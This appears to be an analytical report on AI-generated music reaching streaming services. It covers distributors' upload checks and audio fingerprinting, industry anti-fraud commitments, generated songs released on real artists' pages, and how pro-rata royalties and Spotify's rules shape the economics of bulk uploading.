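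How SIQA obtained the tracks matters much more. Artists submitted them to its charts and disclosed how they had used AI. The 828 artists in the first sample submitted fewer than two tracks each on average, and 68.3% of submissions came from the United States. These artists want an audience and don't mind disclosing their use of AI, whereas someone with 1,000 anonymous tracks who plans to collect royalties quietly has no reason to enter a chart.

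SIQA classed only 19.2% of the tracks in the sample as fully generated, 48.4% as AI-assisted and 33% as hybrid, a category that includes songs in which a model imitates the artist's own voice. Some of those hybrids would count as fully generated if the test were whether a model produced all the sound. Even so, the sample covers AI music in a broad sense, and the 75.8% figure may not hold for fully generated tracks alone.

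Deezer's figures give another reason for caution. Generated tracks made up 39% of Deezer's uploads in January 2026. If 75.8% of those tracks came through DistroKid, DistroKid's generated tracks would have been about 30% of all uploads. DistroKid claims to deliver 30% to 40% of all new music, so between three quarters and nearly all of its deliveries would have been fully generated. That is hard to believe when so many of its customers are ordinary musicians. If DistroKid delivers half of all uploads, the proportion falls to about 59%, which is more plausible but still very high. Either DistroKid is larger than it claims, SIQA's sample overstates DistroKid's share of generated music, or Deezer's detector overcounts generated tracks.

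DistroKid's share of the sample is still about twice its claimed 30% to 40% share of all music. Part of that gap is unrelated to AI, because the figure for all music includes releases from record companies, which don't use DistroKid, while nearly everyone in SIQA's sample releases their own work. A fairer comparison would be with DistroKid's share of self-released music, which must be higher. Low prices and permissive rules may explain the rest of the gap. DistroKid could settle much of this by publishing how many tracks its detection software analyses and flags each month, which Universal and Sony have asked a court to make it disclose.

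### What distributors' rules allow

DistroKid accepts AI-generated music, but uploaders must declare it, according to AI Musicpreneur. Interspace Music's *CVC Capital Partners to Acquire Majority Stake in DistroKid* reports that the rules also forbid imitating a human artist's voice, likeness or identity, and uploading "mass-generated spam". Someone who uploads 1,000 generated songs could declare them all and still break the spam rule, depending on how DistroKid interprets it. An uploader who wrote lyrics for each song would have a better case than one who reused the same prompt a thousand times, but DistroKid might not be able to tell the difference from the finished files.

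CD Baby rejects AI-generated music outright, according to AI Musicpreneur. Yet 2.1% of SIQA's first sample, or about 33 tracks, came through CD Baby. Some may have been AI-assisted songs that the ban doesn't cover, and the uploaders of others may not have mentioned the AI.

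## What is checked before a track is published

A singer with one home recording and a bulk uploader with 1,000 generated songs go through much the same checks. Distributors and streaming services designed most of these checks to catch stolen recordings, badly formatted releases and customers they can't legally pay, and a newly generated song usually raises none of those problems. The details vary, but companies normally check the account first, then the text and artwork, then the sound.

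### The account and the rights declaration

The sign-up form on DistroKid's home page, *Music Distribution Services*, asks for an email address and password, or a Google or Apple login. The customer then pays the annual fee and later supplies payout and tax details to collect any royalties. These steps might stop someone with a declined card or a false tax number, but they don't screen the music.

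Some distributors also verify identity, typically by comparing a passport or driving licence with a photo of the customer's face. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. The check makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, but it doesn't prevent a person with a valid passport from uploading 1,000 generated songs.

The uploader must also declare that they hold the rights. The distributor mostly takes this declaration on trust, because there is no complete register of who owns each new recording. Whether a Suno user holds the rights to a song depends partly on their plan, which the distributor can't normally tell from the audio file.

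### Metadata and artwork

Software then checks that the uploader has filled in the required fields, that the cover is square and large enough, and that the title and image contain no forbidden material, such as a web address. The distributor can accept the release, return it for correction or refuse it. These checks don't disadvantage generated songs, and an experienced bulk uploader may well submit neater metadata than the singer does.

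Artist names are harder to check. In UMG Recordings' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2024), Universal and two other music companies accused Believe, the French owner of TuneCore, of distributing tracks "without any effective review". Believe's artists included "Kendrik Laamar" and "Llady Gaga". A table in the complaint lists nine altered copies of well-known recordings. Six have "sped up" or "speed" in the title, and the other three appeared under misspelt names of the original stars. A distributor could have identified all nine by reading the titles and artist names, though the plaintiffs presumably chose blatant examples. Boles reported that the parties settled in April 2026, so no court ruled on the examples.

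Every misspelt name mentioned there is within two letters of the real one, so software that flags names that close would be easy to write. But it would also flag a musician called Blake, because the name differs from Drake by two letters. Someone would then have to review Blake's release, or Blake would have to use another name.

### How audio fingerprinting works

Audio fingerprinting compares a new recording with a database of known ones. Systems differ, but the method that the song-recognition app Shazam made famous shows the principle:

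1. Software divides the recording into short moments and measures the strength of each frequency in each moment.
2. It keeps only the strongest peaks, because they tend to survive compression and background noise.
3. It pairs each peak with a few that follow it, and stores the two frequencies and the time between them. One pair might be 400 hertz, 600 hertz and half a second. A song produces thousands of pairs.
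4. It looks up each pair in the database. Unrelated songs share some pairs by chance, so it also checks whether the matching pairs occur in the same order and with the same spacing in both recordings.
5. If enough pairs line up, it reports a match. The distributor can then block the track, ask the uploader for a licence or pass the case to a reviewer.

A newly generated song passes a check against a database of existing recordings because none of them has the same audio. The model may have learned from many existing songs, but it produces a new sound wave, and any small matches are scattered coincidences. The lack of a match shows only that the recording is not in the database, which is equally true of a singer's home recording. The check also compares recordings rather than compositions, so a generated song with a borrowed melody could pass too.

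Sped-up copies are a different problem, since the original probably is in the database. If someone plays the recording 25% faster, the pair above becomes 500 hertz, 750 hertz and 0.4 seconds. All three numbers have changed, so a simple lookup fails. But 750 divided by 500 is 1.5, the same as 600 divided by 400, so a system that stores ratios can still recognise the pair. Ratios are less distinctive than exact frequencies, though, so false matches are more likely. The system can also change the upload's speed and try again. Testing every speed from 20% slower to 30% faster in steps of 1% would take 51 lookups instead of one.

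Fingerprinting can therefore catch these copies in principle, with some trade-offs. But UMG Recordings alleged that sped-up tracks were "more likely to evade" streaming services' checks, and that Believe knew this.

Even a correct match shows only that two recordings share some audio, not who had it first or whether both musicians licensed the same drum loop from a sample library.

AI music companies could make fingerprinting work on their own songs by adding each one to the database. At Suno's 7 million songs a day, that would add about 2.5 billion recordings a year, ten times as many as streaming services hold. Registering only downloaded songs would be far more manageable, especially now that Suno has capped downloads. A match would then identify a song as Suno's without anyone judging its sound, though the check would still miss songs from companies that didn't take part.

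### Duplicate and spam filters

Fingerprinting also helps catch duplicates. Once a distributor has a song on file, a second copy under another title will match it, which makes it harder to release the same piece repeatedly. Someone can still release fifty different piano pieces, which cost only $25 in total to make on Suno.

Spotify announced a broader spam filter in September 2025. According to Music Business Worldwide, it targets accounts that upload in bulk, resubmit the same track with altered metadata, write titles to exploit search, or upload tracks just over 30 seconds long to collect royalties. Spotify stops recommending the tracks and uploaders that the filter flags, but it doesn't refuse the tracks, so people can still find and play them.

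Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks over the previous twelve months, or about 205,000 a day. That is nearly twice Luminate's count of 106,000 new tracks a day, so Spotify must have been removing older music as well, or counting uploads that never appeared in Luminate's figures. The removals came before the filter, so they don't show how well the filter works. The 50 million tracks that Spotify later reported keeping out of recommendations are a better guide to that. Neither number measures how many uploads Spotify refused before publication.

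Distributors and services also hold different evidence. Spotify receives music from every distributor, so it can notice the same song arriving through three of them. But it normally gets an artist name, not the customer's card or account details. If our bulk uploader spreads 1,000 songs over 100 artist names, DistroKid has the records to connect them, but Spotify may not. If the uploader uses four distributors, each one sees only the songs uploaded through it.

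### Detectors, declarations and human review

A detector is the only automated check in the sequence that addresses how the sound was made. It uses the audio to estimate whether a song, or parts of it, are AI-generated. Hypebot's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (2026) describes a detector from Modulate, a Boston company, that assesses vocals and instruments separately, segment by segment. This would help with tracks where a singer records over a generated backing.

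A detector's error rate matters a great deal, but so does the distributor's rule for acting on the result. Under CD Baby's ban, a positive result could be enough to reject a track. At DistroKid, it would mainly help catch people who didn't declare their use of AI. Neither distributor can use a detector to establish whether the uploader wrote the lyrics, has permission to release the song or intends to buy fake plays.

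Many companies still depend on uploaders to declare their use of AI. In September 2025, Spotify backed a DDEX standard for disclosing AI use in vocals, instruments or post-production, and more than a dozen distributors and delivery companies, including DistroKid and CD Baby, agreed to work with it. Spotify also promised not to demote tracks whose uploaders declare AI use. That removes one reason to hide it, but uploaders who present an invented singer as a real person, with a biography and a photograph, still have a reason to do so.

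Human reviewers are most useful for cases that software has flagged. A reviewer can recognize "Arriana Gramde" as a joke aimed at a distributor, or ask Blake for proof of identity. It would be much harder for reviewers to listen to every track.

### Why the checks are thin

Houghton puts DistroKid's daily uploads at about 35,000, well below the 66,000 that the court filings imply. If DistroKid had 50 people reviewing for eight hours every day, they could spend 22 seconds on each track at the higher figure, or 41 seconds at the lower one. At Deezer's 170,000 tracks a day, the same team would have eight seconds per track.

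Distributors also compete on speed. DistroKid advertises that it gets music into stores "10-20x faster" than any rival. It doesn't explain on its home page how it measured this, but the claim suggests it thinks customers want fast releases. A distributor that holds every release for a week of checks risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

Distributors and streaming services can also each expect the other to do some of the checking. Spotify justified closing its own upload programme by pointing to how well distributors kept out infringing music. DistroKid, in turn, pointed to the services in its December 2026 motion against Universal. It called the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong" and, according to Boles, argued that Universal had identified only five instances, among tens of millions of recordings, in which it kept distributing tracks that services had not flagged.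 Those five are only the cases Universal raised, not the result of checking every recording, so they can't be used as an error rate.

When one service finds a problem with a track, the others aren't automatically told. YouTube's fingerprinting system, Content ID, detects when two companies claim the same recording. UMG Recordings accused Believe of conceding such disputes on YouTube and then continuing to deliver the same tracks to other services. Universal has since made a similar accusation against DistroKid. If the accusations are true, the problem is more a lack of will or organisation than of technology, because a distributor knows where it has sent a track and can withdraw it everywhere.

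An uploader rejected by one distributor can try another for free or for $19 to $25. If each distributor independently caught 80% of bad uploads, a person who tried four would have a 59% chance of getting a given track through at least one. In practice the chance would be lower for stolen recordings, since distributors that use the same fingerprint database would tend to catch the same tracks. To lower it for spam and false identities, distributors would have to share information about customers.

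### The industry codes

Distributors and streaming services founded the Music Fights Fraud Alliance in 2023 to combat streaming fraud, mainly by sharing information. Music Business Worldwide's *Believe, EMPIRE, Spotify, Amazon Music and more team up* lists DistroKid, TuneCore, CD Baby, UnitedMasters, Symphonic, Spotify and Amazon Music among the founders. In TuneCore's *Music Platforms Unite to Form Industry-Wide Anti-Fraud Alliance*, Symphonic argued that companies had been facing the problem individually and could act on what they learned from each other. SoundExchange's *Music Fights Fraud Alliance Elects New Leaders and Welcomes 12 New Members* later announced another dozen members.

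The alliance targets fraud, so a generated track with real listeners is largely outside its purpose. Membership also doesn't prove that a company's own checks are good. Universal argued in its September 2026 lawsuit that DistroKid failed to enforce anti-fraud standards despite belonging to the alliance, Houghton reported.

IFPI launched its own scheme, the Streaming Integrity Initiative, on 14 September 2026, the day before Universal sued. The five commitments, as set out by Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, cover most of the weaknesses above. Signatories promise to:

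- verify customers' identities and rights
- screen music for infringement, metadata abuse and "AI-related risks" before release
- investigate suspicious plays and act against repeat offenders
- share information about bad actors where the law allows
- keep auditing and improving their systems

The second promise doesn't require distributors to refuse fully generated tracks, or even to label them. It is vague enough that a company could reasonably decide an original Suno song poses no risk.

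Houghton lists 24 supporters at launch. Nine are the three major record companies and distribution businesses they own, including CD Baby. Others are selective distributors such as Secretly, or bodies that represent independent labels. Ditto and RouteNote, two of the cheapest open distributors, also signed, though their low prices may leave them less money to keep the promises.

DistroKid, TuneCore, UnitedMasters, Amuse and several others were absent. There was still no report by early December 2026 that DistroKid had joined. It could point to its membership of the older alliance, and it may not have wanted to join a scheme whose best-known backer was about to sue it. A public promise can also be used as evidence, as Universal has done with the alliance membership. DistroKid's absence leaves a large gap in any system for stopping banned uploaders from moving between distributors. Stricter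 checks elsewhere could send more of them to DistroKid, even if its own standards don't change.

The list contains no streaming services either, although Keep Music Sound, the campaign website that hosts the initiative, includes a call for them to act together with distributors.

None of these promises looks enforceable. *Musikindustrie will Streaming Fraud auf Vertriebsebene eindämmen* (Schlinger, 2026) describes them as "Selbstverpflichtungen" (voluntary commitments), and neither Schlinger nor Houghton mentions penalties or outside inspection. A breach would also be hard to prove without agreed figures for how many uploads a distributor must screen or how many bad ones it may miss. The wording is still more demanding than that of IFPI's earlier *Anti stream manipulation code* (2021), under which rights holders agreed to take "reasonably appropriate and proportionate actions" when they had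 reasonable evidence of manipulation.

### The case for light checks

Light checks let musicians release songs without first persuading a company that their work is worth the effort. In *Trust, Safety & Integrity in Music Distribution*, Haddad credits digital distribution with opening the industry to millions of artists, but also warns about fraud and AI music with unclear rights. Haddad works for Revelator, which signed IFPI's scheme, so this argument doesn't come only from companies that want to avoid oversight.

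Stricter checks also favour people with paperwork. When Spotify announced its 2025 policies, Universal called for "chain-of-custody certification", which would presumably mean documenting how the rights passed from the performer to the uploader. A record company has contracts for its recordings, but a singer who recorded at home may have only her word and her project files.

Fast release matters to musicians as well as to spammers. Söderblom, the chief product officer of Amuse, wrote that artists raised its importance every time the distributor surveyed them.

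Checks can also block honest musicians by mistake. If only half of the 66,000 tracks that DistroKid delivers each day came from honest musicians, a check that wrongly refused 1% of those would block 330 a day, or about 120,000 a year. Each would need an appeal and someone with time to read it. The Fader's *How music distributors, bots, and streaming platforms are stopping legitimate artists* (2024) found that little help was available to musicians such as Devi McCallion, who struggled to collect royalties after dubious claims of illicit streams.

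Musicians reported mistaken removals after Universal's lawsuit. The musician McGwire told followers that six of his songs had disappeared, one of them for allegedly using an uncleared sample from a song released two years after his. Other artists reported losing cover versions they were paying licence fees for through DistroKid, according to Houghton. DistroKid responded that Universal's claims had led to the removal of only "a very small number" of recordings, and that it regretted the disruption.

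But these takedowns removed published music, including songs that had been available for years. They are at least as good an argument for checking before release, when a mistake might make a musician miss a release date but wouldn't take away an existing audience. Light checks at upload don't prevent wrongful decisions if a rights holder's complaint later triggers a hurried round of takedowns.

Much of the conflict comes from treating all uploaders alike. A distributor could publish the singer's song after a quick automated check, but ask for identification or a conversation when a new customer uploads hundreds of tracks in a month. Some prolific musicians would have to wait, and a determined spammer would open more accounts to stay under the limit. But each account would need its own subscription. If each released ten songs, releasing 1,000 through DistroKid would take 100 subscriptions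 at $24.99 each, or about $2,500, instead of one.

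## Generated tracks released under real artists' names

Extra checks on customers who upload hundreds of tracks would miss someone who releases one song under another musician's name. A song submitted under her name can appear on her artist page next to her own recordings, where her fans look for new music, even if it doesn't sound like her.

### How a song reaches the wrong page

Unrelated acts often share a name, so Spotify gives each artist page its own identifier. The ISRC can't be used to tell these acts apart, because every new recording gets a new one.

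A distributor can send a song with the identifier of an artist's page, or with only the artist's name, in which case the service chooses the page. Either way, the information usually comes from the uploader. According to The Playground's *Spotify's Biggest Artist Impersonation Problem*, anyone distributing a song can in many cases assign it to an existing Spotify page. The service relies on the distributor, which relies on the uploader, and none of them has to ask the musician.

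For honest releases, adding songs to the artist's existing page is a sensible default. If Spotify opened a new page whenever it was unsure, a band that changed distributors could have its songs split between two pages, and its followers might never hear about the new songs.

People were exploiting this default before song generators were in wide use. At the end of June 2020, Spotify listed an electronic dance track called "Grasp" as the latest release by TV Girl, an indie band with more than a million monthly listeners. The track stayed on the band's page for two weeks. Input concluded that the distributor, La Cupola Music, had probably reused the band's identifier instead of creating one for a second act of the same name. The Hustle (2020) reported that Spotify told the band anyone could list a song by "TV Girl" because the band did not own the copyright to the name. But copyright doesn't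 normally cover names, and a band would rely on trade mark law instead.

The main effect of AI generators is that people no longer need to already have a song to release under a real artist's name. They can generate a different track for each name they want to use, at about 50 cents a track.

### 404 Media's test

In September 2026, a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media released an AI-generated song as a single by Lathe of Heaven, a punk band from Brooklyn, without the band's knowledge. *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* (Maiberg, 2026) describes making the song, "Riding High", by giving Udio a simple prompt. On 10 September, the song appeared on the band's pages on Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. The singer was not Gage Allison, the band's vocalist, and neither the music nor the cover resembled anything the band had released.

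All four services accepted the same false claim, so the weakness isn't unique to Spotify. The usual checks before publication wouldn't have helped much. The recording was new, so fingerprinting had nothing to match, and the band's name was spelt correctly. Software could compare the voice with the band's earlier records, but it would also flag bands that had changed their singer or style.

Udio had disabled downloads nearly a year before the test. Maiberg's song either predated the change or was taken from Udio some other way, and either way the restriction did not keep the song off streaming services.

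One successful attempt isn't enough to tell how many would fail, but Maiberg wrote that AI music makers were already using the loophole widely. He added that neither the services nor the distributors were taking responsibility for it.

### Dead singers and bands that have stopped

The country singer Blaze Foley died in 1989. In July 2025, his Spotify page listed a new song called "Together", as 404 Media's *Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission* reported the following week. The cover showed someone other than Foley. SoundOn, TikTok's distribution service, had delivered the song.

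Craig McDonald, who owns Foley's label, learned of the song from his wife, according to Futurism. Maiberg told RNZ's *How an AI-generated song ended up on a dead artist's Spotify page* that he found out from an angry fan's Reddit post. Spotify responded only after the story broke, eWeek noted, and the song was gone by 22 July. The Fader (2025) reported that McDonald told 404 Media the responsibility was "all on Spotify" and that the company could fix the problem if it wanted to.

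The copyright line on "Together" named a company called Syntax Error. The same name was attached to a generated song on the page of Guy Clark, a songwriter who died in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *Spotify under fire for AI-generated songs on memorial artist pages*. Spotify removed that song too but did not explain how Syntax Error had been able to post either one.

Living musicians who release little music are also easy targets. In July 2025, the British folk singer Emily Portman, who had released nothing since 2022, discovered an album called *Orca* on her Spotify and Apple Music pages (The Sun Daily, *Musicians warn of AI impersonators uploading fake tracks to streaming platforms*, 2025). Other victims that year included the disbanded group Uncle Tupelo and the electronic musician Sophie, who died in 2021 (Michigan Public, 2025).

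An active band would probably notice an unfamiliar single while checking its own release, but there may be nobody checking the page of a band that split up ten years ago, even though its fans still follow it.

### Who is paid, and who has to complain

When a fan finds a fake track on a real artist's page and plays it, the royalties go through the track's distributor to the account that uploaded it. The Infamists, a band from Denton, Texas, released all their music through CD Baby and would have received nothing from a generated album released through another distributor, according to Dallas Observer's *Denton Band Triumphs Over AI Scam*. Correcting the accounts wouldn't pay the band either, because it doesn't own the fake recording. At best, the distributor could withhold the money from the uploader if it heard about the fake in time.

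Putting a real artist's name on a generated track is valuable because the name brings listeners. If one in a thousand of TV Girl's million monthly listeners played such a track once, it would get 1,000 plays in a month, far more than most tracks get in a year. Those plays would come from real fans, so a system that looks for bots would not flag them.

Spotify's recommendations can also deliver fake releases to fans. Lopatto (2024), in *Not even Spotify is safe from AI slop*, describes finding a fake album attributed to the band HEALTH in Release Radar, Spotify's personalized playlist of new music. Lopatto noticed because the cover looked wrong, but someone listening in the car would have had only the music to judge by.

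The impersonated musician usually has to report the fake track because few other people know it is fake. The uploader's distributor may never have dealt with the musician, the musician's own distributor took no part in the release, and the streaming service receives what looks like an ordinary delivery from a company it trusts. A detector might recognise the song as generated, but that wouldn't show it was fake, because Spotify allows generated music and the musician could have made the song that way on purpose.

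The Needle Drop's *Massive Problem on Spotify* suggested that uploaders are spreading fakes across many smaller artists' pages, hoping those artists won't notice or will lack the influence to get the songs removed. One musician it discussed was told that the song on his page would be moved elsewhere. Moving a song is the right correction when two acts share a name, but a deliberate fake can still earn money for its uploader after it is moved.

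### Spotify's impersonation policy

Spotify prohibits releasing music on another artist's page without permission, and allows vocal imitation only if the imitated artist has authorised it, according to Gadget Hacks. A spokesman told The Washington Post that Spotify removed the viral song "I Run" for breaking its impersonation policy, Beck reported in *The music industry is getting used to AI*. Spotify also says it has permanently removed distributors for repeated or egregious violations, according to American Songwriter.

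The policy serves mainly as grounds for removing a song after someone has found it. Spotify had announced stronger protections against impersonation a year before Maiberg's test, but "Riding High" was still released. Weeks before the test, *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that spam operations were putting generated tunes on numerous jazz artists' profiles.

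Record companies are sending complaints in bulk. Sony Music had asked services to remove more than 260,000 AI deepfakes by October 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Spotify abre a todos os artistas sua ferramenta contra deepfakes* (2026), which cites Billboard. That is nearly twice the figure Sony gave in March, an increase of roughly 600 a day. The number doesn't measure hijacked pages, because it counts Sony's own requests and a deepfake can copy a singer's voice without appearing on the singer's page. It does suggest that a label with staff to search for imitations finds many of them, while an independent singer has to do the searching herself.

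### Approval by the artist

Spotify's most direct remedy is Artist Profile Protection, which it began testing in March 2026. The tool notifies artists when a release arrives under their name. In the first version, releases that needed an artist's approval would not appear on the artist's page without it. Spotify recommended the tool to artists who had common names, had experienced repeated mistakes or were "not actively releasing music".

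Spotify then reversed the default when it opened the tool to all artists on 17 November 2026. Under the new default, releases went live as scheduled unless the artist stepped in, according to *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists* (Houghton, 2026). An artist who has switched the tool on can remove their name from a release before it appears or during the 28 days afterwards. Spotify then removes the release from their page, their statistics and the recommendations sent to their listeners.

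According to *Zo bescherm je je Spotify-profiel tegen AI-fakes* (Hans, 2026), the original behaviour remains available as an advanced setting called "Block releases", which Spotify was still testing with a limited group. Artists with this setting also receive an "artist key", a private code to share with distributors they trust. A song delivered with the key needs no further approval.

The change of default makes sense for a busy musician, because under "Block releases" a singer who forgets to approve her own single may miss her release date, and approval can take up to 24 hours. But the change removes most of the benefit for people who have stopped releasing music. If nobody reads the notifications, the present default lets through a fake that the first version would have kept off the page. Hans gives the example of Moke, a Dutch band that stopped some time ago and whose page was still receiving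 new releases by AI artists in November 2026.

"Block releases" would suit estates and disbanded groups better, since they have few release dates to miss. But it has to be switched on, and only someone with an administrator or editor role in the artist's Spotify account can do that.

The tool has other gaps. Spotify exempted releases from some delivery companies during the test, and Hans reported that artists still could not refuse some releases after the wider launch. The 28-day limit also excludes older fakes, which artists have to report through a form. A refused release can stay on Spotify under other names, and refusing it has no effect on other services, as RouteNote pointed out. If Lathe of Heaven had been using the tool in September, it could have taken "Riding High" off one of its four pages. Ormella, an artist who spoke to TIME (2026), welcomed the tool but also complained that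 it has no effect on other services.

Spotify describes itself as the first and only streaming service to give artists this much control. Tidal instead banned fully generated music in November, an approach White contrasted with Spotify's. The ban would cover "Riding High" under any artist's name if Tidal recognised the song as generated, but it would not cover a human-made song falsely released under a real artist's name.

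### Verified pages and identity checks

Spotify also launched a verification scheme, Verified by Spotify, in 2026. Verification can help listeners distinguish real musicians from invented ones, but it doesn't show that a musician released every song on their page, and a badge could make a fake song there more convincing. The fake Lathe of Heaven song appeared on the band's Spotify page, which Maiberg describes as verified.

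A distributor's identity check, such as asking for a passport, can show who an uploader is, but not whether that person belongs to the band Lathe of Heaven. The check would still discourage some impostors, because a court could identify the uploader.

A more useful check would verify that the uploader is authorized to add music to the artist's page. The first time a distributor's customer tried to add music to an existing page, the service could ask the page's owner to confirm it, and put the song on a separate page if nobody replied. Once the owner had confirmed an account, its later releases would go through without delay. An honest band would need to confirm only when it changed distributors. Spotify's artist key already works in a similar way, but only for the few artists with the advanced setting.

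By December 2026, Spotify could remove fake tracks after a complaint, and any artist on the platform who watched for new fakes could remove their name from most of them. An approval requirement that protects artists who aren't watching existed only as a limited test.

### The law on voices and likenesses

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's name, likeness and voice, including simulations of that voice. It allows claims against people who knowingly distribute an unauthorised imitation and against companies whose tools are mainly used to make them. The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide over realistic digital replicas and require online services to remove them after a complaint. Members of both houses of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Both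 measures cover cloned voices better than hijacked artist pages. "Riding High" did not imitate Gage Allison's voice, and Lathe of Heaven is a band's name rather than a person's, so the band would probably have to rely on trade mark law or the services' own rules.

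## How payment per stream rewards mass uploading

An AI-generated track released under an invented name earns money the same way a singer's home recording does. Both earn a share of the royalty pool, the part of a streaming service's revenue that goes to rights holders. Most large services divide this pool pro rata, so a recording's share of the pool equals its share of all counted streams.

### The pro-rata formula

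Suppose the pool for one country and month is R, and listeners there play S counted streams. A recording with s of those streams earns:

R × s / S

Spotify pays out roughly two thirds of its music revenue in royalties. About four fifths of that payout is for recordings and the rest is for songwriting. In 2024, a share of one in every million streams generated around $10,000, according to Spotify's *How do artists and songwriters get paid?* (2023), a page the company has since updated. That figure seems to include both kinds of royalty, so the recording's part would be about $8,000.

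The formula does not set a fixed price per stream. Dividing R by S gives the average payment per stream, which changes every month. If subscribers play 10% more music and pay the same fees, the average falls by about 9%. It also varies by country and by plan, since a paying subscriber adds more to the pool than a free listener who hears advertisements.

ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* gave the popular estimate of $0.003 to $0.005 per stream in 2024 but warned that it isn't exact. The distributor iMusician uses €0.004 in its examples. At $0.004 per stream, 1,000 streams earn $4.

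Pro-rata payment doesn't in itself favour large catalogues. In *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025), Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues proved that an artist paid this way gains nothing by splitting the same streams among several identities. Ten thousand plays earn $40 whether they belong to one song or to a thousand. Mass uploading therefore pays only if the extra tracks attract extra plays, but song generators have made it very cheap to produce more tracks and see whether they do.

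### The uploader's break-even point

An uploader who downloads 1,000 songs from Suno at 50 cents each and releases them through DistroKid for $24.99 spends about $525. At $0.004 a stream, recovering that takes about 131,000 plays, or an average of 131 per song. The average rises to 175 at $0.003 a stream and falls to 105 at $0.005.

If each song costs c, the distributor's annual fee is F, the uploader releases N tracks and a stream pays p, the break-even number of plays per track is:

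c / p + F / (N × p)

With these prices, the first term is 125 plays per song, regardless of how many songs there are. The second term is 625 plays per song for ten songs and six for 1,000. Someone with ten songs therefore needs 750 plays on each, while someone with 1,000 needs 131.

The result depends heavily on how the uploader exports the songs from Suno. The last row of this table is for an uploader who exports 1,000 songs through Suno Studio in a single month, assuming a song still uses five credits.

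| Way of getting 1,000 songs out of Suno | Cost of songs | Cost with DistroKid | Break-even plays per track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro plan before the September 2026 cap, two months | $20 | $44.99 | 11 |
| Capped downloads | About $500 | About $525 | 131 |
| Premier plan with exports through Studio | $30 | $54.99 | 14 |

The cap on downloads made the business roughly twelve times harder, but exporting through Studio undoes most of that.

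Deciding whether to upload one more track is easier still, because the uploader has already paid DistroKid. The track is worth uploading if its expected plays, multiplied by the pay per stream, exceed the cost of making it. A song made on a fully used Premier plan costs 1.5 cents, so four plays are enough. If the track has already been made, uploading it costs nothing extra, and any expected play justifies releasing it. A singer who spends a week on a recording needs far more plays to make the work worthwhile.

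Spending two minutes on a title, a cover and a form, at $15 an hour, adds another 50 cents to the cost of each upload, which takes 125 plays to earn back. Anyone uploading in bulk would presumably use software to fill in the forms.

Whether a mass uploader makes money depends on the average number of plays per track, not the typical number. Almost half of all tracks on streaming services got fewer than ten plays in 2025, so a typical track wouldn't break even by any of the routes above. But in a batch of 1,000 tracks, one song with 131,000 plays would pay for the other 999. Without figures for the average plays of generated tracks, it's hard to say whether most people who do this make or lose money.

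### Short tracks and noise

Spotify counts a song stream after 30 seconds of listening, according to its page *How your streams are counted*, so a ten-minute piece earns no more per play than a 31-second one. An hour of three-minute songs produces 20 streams, worth about 8 cents, while an hour of 31-second tracks produces 116, worth about 46 cents. An uploader could also cut one four-minute download from Suno into seven tracks long enough to count, which would partly offset the cap. The uploader would risk being caught by Spotify's spam filter, which targets such tracks.

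Many uploaders were cutting noise into 31-second segments for playlists that people left on repeat, according to *How Spotify and Deezer are changing the streaming payment model*, by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis. Listeners might not notice a rain recording stopping after half a minute, as they would with a song. In late 2023, Spotify announced that noise tracks would have to last at least two minutes to earn royalties and that it would seek deals with the companies supplying them to pay much less for a play of noise than for a play of music, Fortune (2023) reported. Houghton, in *Spotify is now calculating royalties differently*, cited reports that the new rate would be 20% of the old one.

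Someone who sleeps to rain sounds for eight hours produces 929 streams if the audio is cut into 31-second tracks, which earn $3.72 at the music rate. Two-minute tracks produce 240 streams and earn 96 cents, or 19 cents at a fifth of the rate. Under the old rules, thirty nights of 31-second tracks would have earned the uploader over $110 from one listener, several times the price of a subscription. The difference would have come out of other artists' share of the royalty pool.

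Spotify's noise rules cover white noise, nature sounds, machine noises, sound effects, silence and non-spoken ASMR (quiet sounds meant to relax the listener), but not generated piano music for falling asleep to. Paying less for noise was a sensible way to discourage bulk uploads when noise was the cheapest audio to make. Suno can now produce piano music for about the same price, and Spotify pays the full rate for it.

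### The 1,000-stream minimum

Since April 2024, Spotify has included a track in the recording pool only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* says the track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which the company keeps secret. VUT, the German association of independent music companies, puts it at 50. According to TuneCore's help pages, a track earns from all its streams in the month it qualifies, but not from streams in earlier months.

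The table shows what 1,000 tracks with a combined 150,000 streams a year would earn at $0.004 a stream, assuming every track above the minimum has already qualified.

| How the plays are spread | Royalties without the minimum | Royalties with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 150 plays on every track | $600 | $0 |
| 1,050 plays on 100 tracks, 50 on the rest | $600 | $420 |
| 14,010 plays on 10 tracks, 10 on the rest | $600 | $560 |

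A catalogue of rarely played tracks that made a profit before 2024 may now earn nothing on Spotify. More popular tracks earn almost as much as before, so an uploader has good reason to promote only the songs that show early signs of success. But the uploader doesn't know in advance which songs those will be, and thirteen tracks with just over 10,000 plays each would still cover the $525 cost of 1,000 tracks. Spotify's minimum play count therefore weakens the incentive to upload in bulk without removing it. Tracks that fall short of the minimum may also still earn money on other services, where it doesn't apply.

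Spotify justified the rule by pointing to tens of millions of tracks that earned an average of three cents a month. Distributors typically require a balance of $2 to $50 before a withdrawal, so much of this money never reached anyone. Spotify put the total at $40 million a year. That is consistent with tracks above the minimum receiving 99.5% of streams, since the remaining 0.5% of about $8 billion in recording royalties is $40 million. The rule doesn't change the size of the pool, so each qualifying track earns about 0.5% more.

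Spotify's minimum applies to beginners as well as bulk uploaders. A singer whose ten songs get 900 plays each earns nothing for the recordings, though she would once have earned about $36. She still earns songwriting royalties, because the minimum applies only to recording royalties. iMusician objects that her listeners' plays now raise the income of artists who already have larger audiences. That is true, but the amount is at most about $4 per song a year, and an uploader with 1,000 songs loses far more in total.

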